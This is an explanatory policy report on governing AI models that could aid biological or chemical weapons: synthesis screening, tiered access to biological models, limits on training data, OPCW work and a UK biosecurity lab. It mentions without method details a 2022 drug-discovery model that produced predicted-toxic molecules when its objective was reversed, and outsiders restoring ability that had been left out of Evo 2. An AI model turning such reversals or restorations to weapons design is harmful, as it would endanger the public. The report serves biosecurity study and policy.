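- Policies and public information leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and with little trouble.
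- In realistic test attacks, 90% of suppliers correctly identify worrying sequences.

Even if the industry met both numerical targets, some suppliers would still miss a dangerous order. The second target matters because an attacker who has to guess which supplier is careless risks a report to the police with every attempt. That uncertainty is hard to maintain alongside certification, because researchers need to know which suppliers have qualified, and a public list of them also suggests which have not. Universal coverage would remove most of this problem, because every legal supplier would then be on the list.

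Monrad and colleagues call the November policy a big step towards the targets. They promise to give screening a lower priority if new technology makes it less reliable, and Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other parts of the supply chain, such as automated laboratories and contract research companies. Funders rarely say in advance that they might back their main cause less, and this promise makes Sentinel Bio's support for screening more believable.

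Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, among the main challenges for screening policy. NIST will need advice from the large suppliers and the makers of screening software because they know the most about the subject. These companies could press for standards that favor their own products, or for requirements expensive enough to drive out smaller rivals. Major American suppliers support a universal law, which could reflect concern for public safety, a wish to raise their competitors' costs, or both.

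The large suppliers already pay for screening, so a universal rule mostly takes away an unfair advantage from careless companies. That is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't settle who should write the details. The policy has some protection against industry influence, since NIST sets the standards and tests the results itself. Hopkins also recommends building on NIST's benchmarks, which measure what a screener can do. A company would find it harder to bend such a test in its favour than a rule that prescribes a particular method. Both protections depend on NIST having its own experts. If Congress doesn't pay for them, NIST will have to borrow experts from the companies it is supposed to test.

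## An international forum and its plan for managed access to biological models

Managed access limits who can use the models that produce the riskiest designs, so it takes effect before synthesis screening. Since 2024, NTI has been trying to get scientists, companies and officials from several countries to agree on how to manage access, mainly through the AIxBio Global Forum.

### The members and their working method

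NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* describes a group of more than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts, 19 of whom chose to be listed publicly. Those listed include people from universities and research groups in Nigeria, Jordan, India, Singapore and China, one person from Google DeepMind and one from the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. No other maker of general-purpose models is on the list, and the only government agency is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research. NTI says that policymakers take part, so some unlisted members may work for governments.

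NTI does not name a funder for the Global Forum. Sentinel Bio, which has a member in the group, funded the managed-access framework that NTI published in 2026.

Small technical groups prepare work for the full membership to discuss. One deals with biological design tools, and another watches for new developments and considers how to assess their risks. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in China and Singapore, added a group on testing, with technical help from SecureBio. The testing group's participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that test models for biological capabilities.

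The new group wants to agree on the minimum contents of a test report. NTI explains that one organisation's results may influence decisions elsewhere, and that readers can mistake a difference between two tests for a difference between two models. A shared format would help a British tester interpret a Chinese result without seeing the test questions. The format will be voluntary, and NTI (2026) warns that none of these tests directly measures biological risk.

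### A statement and a series of side events

In July 2025, more than 35 experts joined the Global Forum in a public warning. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* argues that AI could make biological weapons easier to build and more harmful, and could weaken the defences against them. The signatories thought that, without enough safeguards, a malicious actor might be able to design a pathogen worse than any in nature "within the next few years".

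The list has since grown to 43 names, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic is the only signatory who lists a maker of general-purpose models as her employer. All signed as individuals.

The statement calls on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop safeguards together, but does not give any of them a particular task. NTI adds its own, more specific advice in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It wants governments and private funders to pay for safeguards, research funders to reward responsible development, and governments to spread good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. Leaving this advice out of the statement probably made it easier to get signatures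 from both China and the United States.

NTI took the statement to Geneva, where member countries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, were discussing how to strengthen it. NTI hosted a lunchtime event there on 13 August 2025. Its *A Call to Action* (2025) lists three speakers: Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and the consultant Nikki Teran. NTI returned in December with 11 students and early-career professionals for two more events. Such side events let diplomats hear from specialists but are not part of the negotiations.

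INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), a separate set of 20 proposals for the December meeting, went further. Fourteen organisations endorsed it, including a Russian university, three Chinese organisations and a Guinean trade-policy centre. One proposal is that governments consider limiting open access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Five of the 14 endorsers also have someone in the Global Forum, so the two efforts are not independent evidence of agreement. Still, an organisation commits itself more by endorsing a proposal than by letting an employee sign one.

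The convention has been slow to develop a permanent source of scientific advice. Experts met alongside another session in Geneva in August 2026 to discuss how to design one, according to the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026).

### The workshop in Paris

On 11 February 2025, six months before NTI's August event in Geneva, NTI and RAND brought together a different group of about 25 experts during the AI Action Summit in Paris. The group included model developers, biosecurity specialists and staff of the national AI safety institutes. Several of these institutes test models, so they could put some of the ideas into practice. But the participants came from "advanced industrial economies", according to *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), so the workshop lacked the African and Indian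 members who later gave the Global Forum a wider view.

The participants filled in questionnaires beforehand and discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and ways to share resources. They wanted to replace broad scenarios with "if–then" rules, in which a measurable sign of danger sets off a response agreed in advance. Panjabi's three triggers for AI follow the same logic. The participants also asked for safe ways to test misuse, and for AI and biosecurity specialists to share warnings without exposing private information.

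RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* lists eight proposed actions. One is to form "coalitions of the willing", groups that start work without waiting for everyone to agree. Another is to find organisations, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), that could act as contact points between sectors.

The Paris recommendations are more practical than the Global Forum's statement, since a testing institute could start writing an if–then rule immediately, but neither is binding. The most direct link between the two meetings was a suggestion in Paris, reported by NTI, that the safety institutes take part in the Global Forum. However, no institute appears on the forum's public membership list.

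### NTI's framework for managed access

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) turned the general idea into a procedure. Sarah Carter is a consultant who also advises CEPI, the vaccine coalition, and Greg Butchello works for NTI. They interviewed people who had restricted access to biological tools or considered doing so, consulted 15 other specialists, and discussed a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025.

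The procedure depends on how much the model could contribute to misuse and how much access the user wants. A user may download the full model, with its code, data and weights, or use it through an application programming interface (API), which sends requests to a copy on the host's computers and returns the answers. Carter and Butchello recommend lighter checks for API users, because the host keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual requests.

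| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with another molecule | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus widely used in gene therapy | The same users, if they have a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
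| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Developers choose the level themselves. They start from a list of possible misuses, adapted from the RAND Europe and CLTR index, and consider a higher level if the model learned from new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but they acknowledge that many developers can't get one. Letting developers choose the level creates the same conflict of interest as in the protein designers' pledge.

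The checks on users become stricter in three steps. To establish that someone is *identifiable and legitimate*, the host confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish that they have *a reason to need the model*, the host also confirms their identity, for example by video call or from a government document, and looks for signs of scientific work, such as publications. To establish that they have *a specific project*, the host checks the plans against grant papers, asks about the institution's support or oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the work.

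### Two researchers and two models

Suppose Maria works at a large university and Daniel at a research institute that opened two years ago. Daniel's institute has no website, and its staff use ordinary webmail accounts. Both want to know which of several possible drugs might attach to a certain protein, and the level 1 model in the table can help. Each downloads it without any check and may share it with colleagues.

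Carter and Butchello also want managed access for the gene-therapy model, which they place at level 3. Gene therapists often use a harmless virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, but some patients are already immune to the virus, so the treatment fails. The model designs versions of the virus that avoid this immunity. It is unlikely to work on other viruses, which is why they do not put it at the highest level.

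If Maria uses the API, an automatic check of her university email address may be enough. The same check would probably reject Daniel, so a person would have to look for another sign of his affiliation, such as membership of a scientific group, or accept a reasonable explanation. One specialist whom Carter and Butchello interviewed recommended human review for this reason.

Suppose Maria and Daniel then both ask to download the full model to adapt it. They show identification on a video call. Maria has a page of publications, but Daniel has none, so he has to rely on his explanation again. Anyone who gets the model should sign a licence that forbids further sharing.

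Daniel could therefore get everything Maria gets, but only if someone has time to consider his case and is willing to believe him. The framework sets no deadline for a decision and gives him no way to appeal. At level 4, he might also need grant papers or evidence of oversight that a new institute doesn't have.

The checks could also approve the wrong person. Maria's email address and publications show that she is a scientist, but they reveal little about what she intends to do. Someone at a respected university who wanted to misuse the model would pass the early checks faster than Daniel. Monitoring is the main protection against such a person, and it works only when people use the model through the API. A host could flag an unusual number of requests, or a request about a dangerous pathogen sent to a model meant for other work. Carter and Butchello describe many of these methods as underdeveloped.

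### Restricting the data

Restricting a model achieves little if anyone can train another one like it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues in February 2026, proposed also restricting the most dangerous training data. The proposal followed a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering. After the anniversary conference, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call for controls on data.

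A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
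| 2 | How viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics behave, including how they move between species | Accreditation of the user's identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread or cause disease | Approval of each use |
| 4 | How changes could make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known ones | Screening in advance |

For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. OpenSAFELY already does this with health records in England. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside this environment. Such systems are expensive, especially if they have enough computing power to train AI, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories could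 use.

They also propose an independent Pathogen Data Board. They doubt that an agency that funds scientists can judge risks objectively, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has run much of the earlier oversight, is the world's largest funder of basic research. The board would write rules clear enough for researchers to apply without guessing. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed date and could appeal to an independent body. NTI's framework lacks both protections. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists, which would avoid the main gap in the November 2026 policy on DNA orders.

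Johns Hopkins and EBRC disagreed in 2024 over whether controls on data were practical, and several people at Johns Hopkins helped write the new proposal. It addresses part of EBRC's objection by covering only newly created data and exempting most biology, but not the point that a laboratory abroad could produce a similar dataset and publish it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can last only if every country with important biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

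The levels also rest on an assumption that may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues expect measurements of what a virus does to be more dangerous than its sequence alone, because biology is too complicated for a model to infer what a virus does from its sequence. If models learn to do this, the levels will need revision. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce.

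### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 shows that a developer can limit a model's training data without any of these rules. The Arc Institute and its partners trained the model on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code from every branch of life. They kept viruses that infect bacteria but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. A table from NVIDIA, which helped to develop the model, lists this exclusion under the heading of safety.

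The exclusion worked on the original model, which performed poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect people, as did the version of ESM3 that Johns Hopkins cited in 2024. But the Arc Institute released the model's weights, code and training data, and its *AI can now model and design the genetic code* called it the largest fully open AI model to date. Later work showed that outsiders could restore some of the missing ability.

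At its release, Evo 2 resembled the example of a level 2 model in NTI's framework. Under that framework, anyone could have used the model through an API, but only identifiable, legitimate users could have downloaded its weights. This mild restriction would have given the developers a record of who had the weights.

The Arc Institute made this choice without needing outside approval. Bloomfield and colleagues would rather have scientists and governments decide together which data are too risky, so that safety doesn't depend on each developer's judgement. A public process would also help with models trained on private data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do if its training data are secret or controlled by a state.

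### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI is trying to build managed access into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine from the start. The engine is meant to help researchers respond to "Disease X", a name for an unknown disease that could cause a pandemic. AI agents would combine data and tools for each stage of the work, from tracking a pathogen to designing a vaccine and preparing documents for regulators. CEPI wants people around the world to be able to use the engine, especially in an emergency.

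Such a system would be most useful to vaccine designers if it contained detailed data on dangerous viruses, but that data would also be the most useful to an attacker. CEPI's advisers describe a tiered system in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* (Carter and Olsen), in which users of riskier data or tools would go through stricter checks. It would also protect patients' records, human genomes and companies' trade secrets. Combining these purposes is sensible because users would already have to sign agreements to see private data, and CEPI could add biosecurity conditions to those agreements.

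Sentinel Bio is a partner in this work, and RAND is identifying ways someone might misuse the engine. CEPI also plans to secure the data, assess the models that go into the engine, and possibly use another AI agent to watch for suspicious activity.

In November 2025 CEPI invited experts from several countries to discuss the engine's biosecurity, including how to ensure that responsible users everywhere could access it. The question came up again at a workshop that CEPI held with WHO's Regional Office for Africa in Nairobi on 3 and 4 March 2026. Participants wanted local circumstances to be considered when deciding who counts as trusted, and they wanted the people overseeing those decisions to be representative and to work openly.

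CEPI has promised to define clear, objective criteria in advance, which may be hard to combine with the flexibility that participants asked for. A fixed rule treats everyone alike, but it would exclude Daniel if it required an institutional email address. A flexible rule could admit him, but it gives more power to whoever applies it. CEPI could reduce the problem by letting regional bodies vouch for institutions they know. It is still working on the engine's governance, and technical development has only just begun, so nobody can yet tell how these checks would work during an outbreak.

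### Open science and the cost of checking users

Many academics have good reasons to release their models openly. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees explains that these committees took years to start giving credit for open software. Most of them still wouldn't count a managed release as an achievement. The academic also worries that university laboratories, where much of the development takes place, couldn't afford to host a model for years.

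Carter and Butchello heard similar concerns. Small organisations told them about cloud computing and legal fees, whereas two US national laboratories had the staff and computers they needed. Most scientific journals and many funders also expect authors to release their data and tools. One group, which had built a detailed model of epidemics for the US government, found few journals that would publish its results without open access to the model.

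In response, the framework proposes that funders pay for hosting and for shared platforms that check users on behalf of many developers. It adds that open models aren't always accessible, because running them takes computing power and technical skill. A biologist with a laptop may get more from an API than from a model's weights. This argument is convincing for people who only want predictions but less so for those who want to examine a model's internals or build on it, so the framework treats peer review and further development as legitimate reasons to ask for full access.

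Funding can solve the hosting problem, but it won't change what promotion committees reward. Journals could do more about that by accepting papers with managed releases, as *Science* did with IBBIS's data tiers, because researchers get credit for publishing in a leading journal however the model was released.

### Fairness between countries

Scientists in poorer countries might lose most from managed access, because common signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions. To address this, Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, free or cheap access and wider use of APIs. But none of the 30 contributors they name works for an institution in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The Nairobi workshop was a better way to find out what African scientists need, and NTI could have consulted the Global Forum's African and Asian members in the same way.

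Trust is also a problem for hosts. Some interviewees thought that a platform run by the US government would deter foreign users. One said that scientists might not want to give their names because their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A host that records who studies what would need to protect those records from governments as well as hackers.

NTI's framework relies on each host to judge legitimacy in good faith. Bloomfield and colleagues describe problems with a similar system at the NIH, where committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions. The board they propose would set deadlines and allow appeals, but scientists abroad may not accept the judgement of a body that the US Congress created. An international organisation such as CEPI could adopt the deadlines and appeals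 without the board.

### Data and models that are already public

In February 2026, Jaime Yassif, who led NTI's biology programme, argued that controls on new datasets could still make a difference even though much data is already public, because scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future models will need. She agrees that trying to remove existing data from the internet would be futile and would harm research and public health. She also acknowledges that nobody has settled how broad the controls on new data would have to be.

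The reply works less well for models, because nobody can recall the Red-rated tools that are already open source. These tools may matter less as better models replace them, but only if developers restrict access to the dangerous replacements.

Outbreaks also complicate managed access, because scientists then need to share data on a dangerous virus quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. This is the right priority in an emergency, but the data would remain public afterwards. The controls would therefore give less protection to data on viruses that had already caused a pandemic than to data on viruses that might cause one.

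### Adoption so far

No developer appears to have announced adopting NTI's framework. Google DeepMind had already introduced its own tiered access for AlphaFold 3, and EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and has released a smaller version openly for academic research. Both companies also had commercial reasons to keep control of their best models, so their choices don't show that a university laboratory would do the same.

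In February 2026, Yassif wrote that NTI would next define its risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI's engine comes closest to putting the framework into practice, and Carter helped to design both. CEPI can write its conditions into contracts with the engine's users, whereas NTI can only try to persuade developers.

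## Chemistry and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

NTI and CEPI are trying to control access to biological models, but the best-known warning about a specialised model came from chemistry. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reported that one of their models had generated thousands of toxic molecules when they changed it to favour toxicity instead of penalising it.

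### How a conference invitation led to a warning

The company looked into this because a Swiss government laboratory invited it to take part in the laboratory's conference series on scientific advances that could affect the bans on chemical and biological weapons. People who design medicines normally treat toxicity as a reason to discard a molecule, but the invitation gave the company a reason to think about people who would want a toxic one.

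The resulting paper, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022), had authors from the company, the Swiss laboratory and a university. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. Someone would still have had to make a molecule to find out whether the model's prediction was right.

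Deciding what to withhold from a study like this is difficult. A list of molecules is easy to withhold, and the OPCW's account includes no structures or settings. The main finding, that the reversal works, is harder to withhold because nobody can warn other developers about it without telling everyone else. The group that found the flaw in DNA screening in 2023 could keep quiet until suppliers had a patch, but in this case there was no such flaw to patch, because drug developers need models that predict toxicity.

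It is also hard to show that governments acted because of the paper. The OPCW's scientific advisers held a workshop on AI in chemistry three months after the paper appeared, but the OPCW traces the workshop to a 2018 recommendation. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), an advisory board to the US State Department warned that AI would probably lower the barriers to chemical and biological weapons.

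A year later the U.S. Department of State offered $4 million for work on the paper's subject. Its call for applications, *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, was open to universities and non-profit organisations until 12 November 2024. The paper may not have been the only reason for the offer, because by then chatbots had also given officials reasons to worry. The call doesn't prove that anyone received the money.

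### How chemical risk differs from biological risk

Chemical weapons poison people directly, often within seconds or minutes. Biological weapons cause disease after hours, days or weeks, and some pathogens then spread between people, as Fakti.bg's *The New Danger* explains. A poison doesn't multiply, so the harm depends on how much someone makes and releases. According to the OPCW, the practical skill needed to make large amounts has helped hold back would-be attackers, as has the difficulty of getting materials and equipment.

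The materials also come from different suppliers, and chemistry has no single product that they could screen the way DNA suppliers screen sequences. Many starting materials have ordinary industrial uses, so a supplier can learn little from one order. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, partly addresses this by listing toxic chemicals and their precursors, the substances used to make them. Governments declare relevant activities, and OPCW inspectors check them. But lists work less well against new substances, and the OPCW's advisers warn that future threats may not be on them.

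Chemistry and biology differ most in their institutions. According to the OPCW (2024), the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members declared. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that China alone had received 710 inspections by March 2025. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026).

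The OPCW also has long-standing ties to chemists. In 2005 it held a workshop with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry on teaching the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and members of one of its advisory boards later helped write The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. Biologists who want to agree on rules for their models have had to build much of this from scratch, as the protein designers did in Seattle.

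These advantages apply only partly to AI. OPCW inspectors know about chemicals and factories, and the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Its established methods may also miss experiments sent to cloud laboratories, because the customer never buys the chemicals or equipment. An authority that monitors purchases would have to check the laboratory's records instead. The OPCW cites a RAND study that found 15 organisations offering cloud laboratory services.

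### What the OPCW has done since 2024

In April 2024 the OPCW's director-general invited ten outside experts to discuss what AI could do for chemistry. AiXist (2025), a non-governmental consortium on AI risks, names IBM, Google DeepMind and the consultancy Accenture among the participants. Three larger projects followed.

| Project | Participants | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research challenge, launched July 2024 | Four teams, chosen from applicants in member states | Up to €65,000 each, from the European Union and Britain | One-year projects on tools for the OPCW |
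| Global conference in Rabat, October 2024 | 190 people from 46 member states | Morocco was co-host; the OPCW's summary gives no cost | Discussion, with an emphasis on access for developing countries |
| Working group on AI, 2025 | 15 experts from 14 countries | The European Union and the United States; China hosted one meeting | 16 recommendations, published in March 2026 |

The research challenge funded ways to use AI, and none of the money was for making chemical models safer. The OPCW suggested projects such as searching documents for new threats, tracing the origin of chemical samples and designing medical treatments. Britain was a funder, and one of the four teams works at its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. OPCW staff and members of its Scientific Advisory Board judged the entries, which gave some protection against favouritism. The 2026 report mentions the challenge only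 as a possible source of ideas for detecting chemicals.

The conference in Rabat brought together governments, academics, non-governmental organisations and the chemical industry. All five of the OPCW's regional groups were represented, but fewer than a quarter of its members attended. It is unclear what the conference changed. The director-general announced the working group in July 2024, three months before the conference, although the OPCW (2025) presents the group as building on the conference's momentum. The conference may have had more influence on the group's advice than on its creation. That advice includes training for member states and pairing countries that are advanced in AI with those that are not.

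### Who advised on AI, and who was missing

The working group's 15 members met three times in person and every two weeks by video. Nine came from universities and other academic institutions. The others included an Austrian army officer, a researcher at a Chinese state institute and a Google DeepMind scientist. Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning how to synthesise molecules, and CAS, which runs databases of chemical information, each had a member. The chair worked for Accenture.

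The group's terms of reference called for representatives of the chemical industry, but no member's listed employer is a chemical manufacturer. Someone from a large manufacturer could have told the group how such companies use AI and which customers worry them. Manufacturers did attend the Rabat conference, and OPCW's *Invitation to Apply for a Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked senior staff from government and the chemical industry to come to Shanghai that June. Both events let companies hear about the risks but gave them no part in writing the group's advice.

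Makers of chemical models were better represented. Six of the 14 outside speakers that the OPCW lists worked for companies, including IBM, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and molecule.one, a Polish company that makes synthesis-planning software. Civil society had no member in the group and only one speaker, from an Italian foundation.

Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or the British and American testing institutes. These organisations know the most about how chatbots answer chemistry questions and how people try to get round the safeguards. The group did use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine members' contributions into drafts, which people then reviewed.

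### What the advisers recommended

Seven of the 16 recommendations are mainly about how the OPCW could use AI, such as software to process governments' declarations, simulations to train inspectors, and a secure chatbot for staff. These uses would help the OPCW do its present job but would do little to stop someone misusing a chemical model.

The most practical recommendation for that purpose is an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. The OPCW would focus especially on tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and would warn vendors about the risks. The report suggests that vendors could verify users, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release.

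The OPCW could keep a list at little cost and without new powers. The list would also fill a gap, since the RAND Europe and CLTR index covers little chemistry. But vendors could ignore the advice, and it would do little about open-source tools. Chemical.AI had both a member and a speaker in the group, so a company likely to be on the list helped shape the recommendation. The group agreed its advice by consensus, which limits any one company's influence but also makes stronger measures easy to block.

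A second recommendation is to give national authorities a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions on a synthesis-planning service. The OPCW may hold workshops with government experts to develop the list. Vendors of these services would have to take part, because they hold the records of the questions. They would also need to know whom to tell when they see suspicious ones. AI companies have the same problem with suspicious biology questions.

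The report also proposes that the OPCW use AI to explore chemicals that resemble known weapons and possible ways to make them. This is close to what Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did for the Swiss conference, except that the OPCW would be looking for threats on purpose. The work is sensible for an organisation that has to recognise new weapons, but the results would be an information hazard, and the recommendation does not specify who could see them.

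### What has changed since the report

The group's advice is not binding. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) describes the group's work as scientific and leaves political decisions to the director-general and the member states. The Scientific Advisory Board also reviews the group's findings, but this review is only weakly independent because three of the group's members, including its chair, sat on the board at the time.

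Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026) reports that the OPCW devoted its annual workshop in South Korea to AI for the first time in June 2026. Member states will next have a chance to make larger changes at the convention's 2028 review conference. Britain wants them to update the inspection system by then to account for new technology, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

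Funding could run short before then. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The United States was also one of the working group's two funders, though the halted funding was not for AI. Several of the recommendations, such as hiring data scientists and building training simulations, would cost far more than a year of meetings.

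### Does the joint label leave chemistry neglected?

Some chemists who work on AI safety complain that "chem-bio" usually means biology. No overall figure seems to exist for chemistry's share of testing or funding, but most of the available evidence supports their complaint. NIST asked about chemical and biological models in 2024 and received answers mainly about biology. Nobody appears to have counted chemical tools the way RAND Europe and CLTR counted biological ones. Active Site's trial did not include a chemical task.

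The DualChem benchmark for chemistry appeared in autumn 2026, more than a year after companies had begun testing their models on virology questions. The AI Safety Fund advertised biosecurity grants at least five times as large as an OPCW challenge award. The State Department's $4 million is an exception to this funding gap, since it exceeds the cost of Active Site's trial and of either of the biology benchmarks that METR priced, but it covered "molecular models", which could include biological ones.

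Chemical risks may get enough attention even though they get less than biological ones. A chemical release can kill many people, but it cannot grow into a pandemic, which is the kind of event RAND's nine measures are meant for. Anyone who ranks dangers by the worst case will reasonably put most of the money into biology.

Chemistry ranks higher when judged by how often people use chemical weapons. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office accuses Russia of repeated nerve agent poisonings and reports more allegations of chemical weapons use in conflicts worldwide. But these cases mostly involve governments, which have their own chemists and little need for a chatbot's help. The strongest reason to spend more on chemistry is therefore the risk from individuals and small groups, and nobody has yet run a laboratory trial to measure how much AI helps them.

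The complaint about quality is more convincing than the one about quantity. Biologists can write a good test around known pathogens and how they spread, but the same approach works poorly in chemistry. A model that can list the properties of 500 poisons may be no more useful than a reference book. It matters more whether the model can help someone fix a failed reaction or make a larger amount, and judging that takes a chemist. If biologists design most of the "chem-bio" tests, a good score could give false reassurance about chemistry.

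There are still good reasons to treat chemistry and biology together. Some weapons belong to both fields, such as biotoxins, which are poisons made by living things. In October 2026 Britain backed a proposal for a network of OPCW laboratories to analyse them. A general-purpose model answers questions on both subjects, so a company can use the same system for both to check users, monitor conversations and close accounts. Separate government institutes for chemistry and biology would duplicate a lot of work, and the existing American institute has a small budget.

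Chemistry has also gained from work on biology. In looking for ways to govern chemical models, the OPCW's advisers took the idea of testing for dangerous abilities before release from a paper about biological models. They also found much of their evidence on cloud laboratories in studies of biotechnology. If the two fields had worked separately, they might have taken years longer to notice each other's ideas.

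Chemistry and biology could share agreements with companies, secure computers and rules on access, but they need separate tests and experts. Developers and government institutes could start by reporting their chemical results separately from their biological ones, because a single "chem-bio" rating doesn't show how many of the questions were about chemistry or whether a chemist marked the answers.

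## The UK AI Biosecurity Lab and its mixed funding

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will cover biology but not chemistry. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own models may add to the danger, have promised in-kind support worth up to £200 million.

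### Defence with AI and the safety of AI

An early-detection system might use AI to compare genetic material in sewage with known viruses and alert officials to anything unfamiliar. The lab could build on existing government work. According to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), 14 departments and agencies already follow outbreaks with the Biothreats Radar, and the government has been developing ways to look for pathogens in wastewater. For countermeasures, a model might suggest vaccine designs or help scientists decide which to test first.

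Neither task changes what a chem-bio model can do or who can use it. Faster vaccine development, part of the rapid response that RAND recommends, would limit the harm only after someone had misused a model. It would help just as much in a natural outbreak, so the money would not be wasted if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

Hindustan Times reported that one of the lab's two aims is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. This goes further than the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), which includes prevention in the lab's general mission but gives the lab no task involving safeguards, model testing or limits on training data. In Britain that work belongs mainly to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). One of its job adverts describes research on monitoring biological AI models and limiting their capabilities.

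The lab may still take on some of this. The civil servant who sets it up will oversee "model-access and red-team arrangements" with AI companies, according to *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab*, a job advert from Britain's science department, DSIT. The government has not explained how the lab and UK AISI would divide such work.

The lab could also create risks. DSIT wants it to build tools from advanced AI, government datasets and classified knowledge of threats, and one proposed programme would study how pathogens evolve. That work could need data on how a virus might become more dangerous, and Bloomfield and colleagues would put such data under their strictest controls. The lab will therefore need the same safeguards as any other developer of biological models. DSIT expects the deputy director to negotiate security controls and rules for releasing results.

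### What makes up the £300 million

The government's £100 million for the lab is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The remaining £65 million will pay for better surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The table lists funding and in-kind support separately.

| Contributor | Stated value | Contribution |
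|---|---|---|
| Government, for the lab | £100 million | Public funding |
| Government, for the rest of the initiative | £65 million | Public funding for surveillance and countermeasures |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | None given | Joint research, and possibly access to Gemini and specialised science models |
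| Basecamp Research | None given | Access to its biological models, and technical expertise |
| Philanthropic donors | None given | The government hopes for donations but has named no donor |

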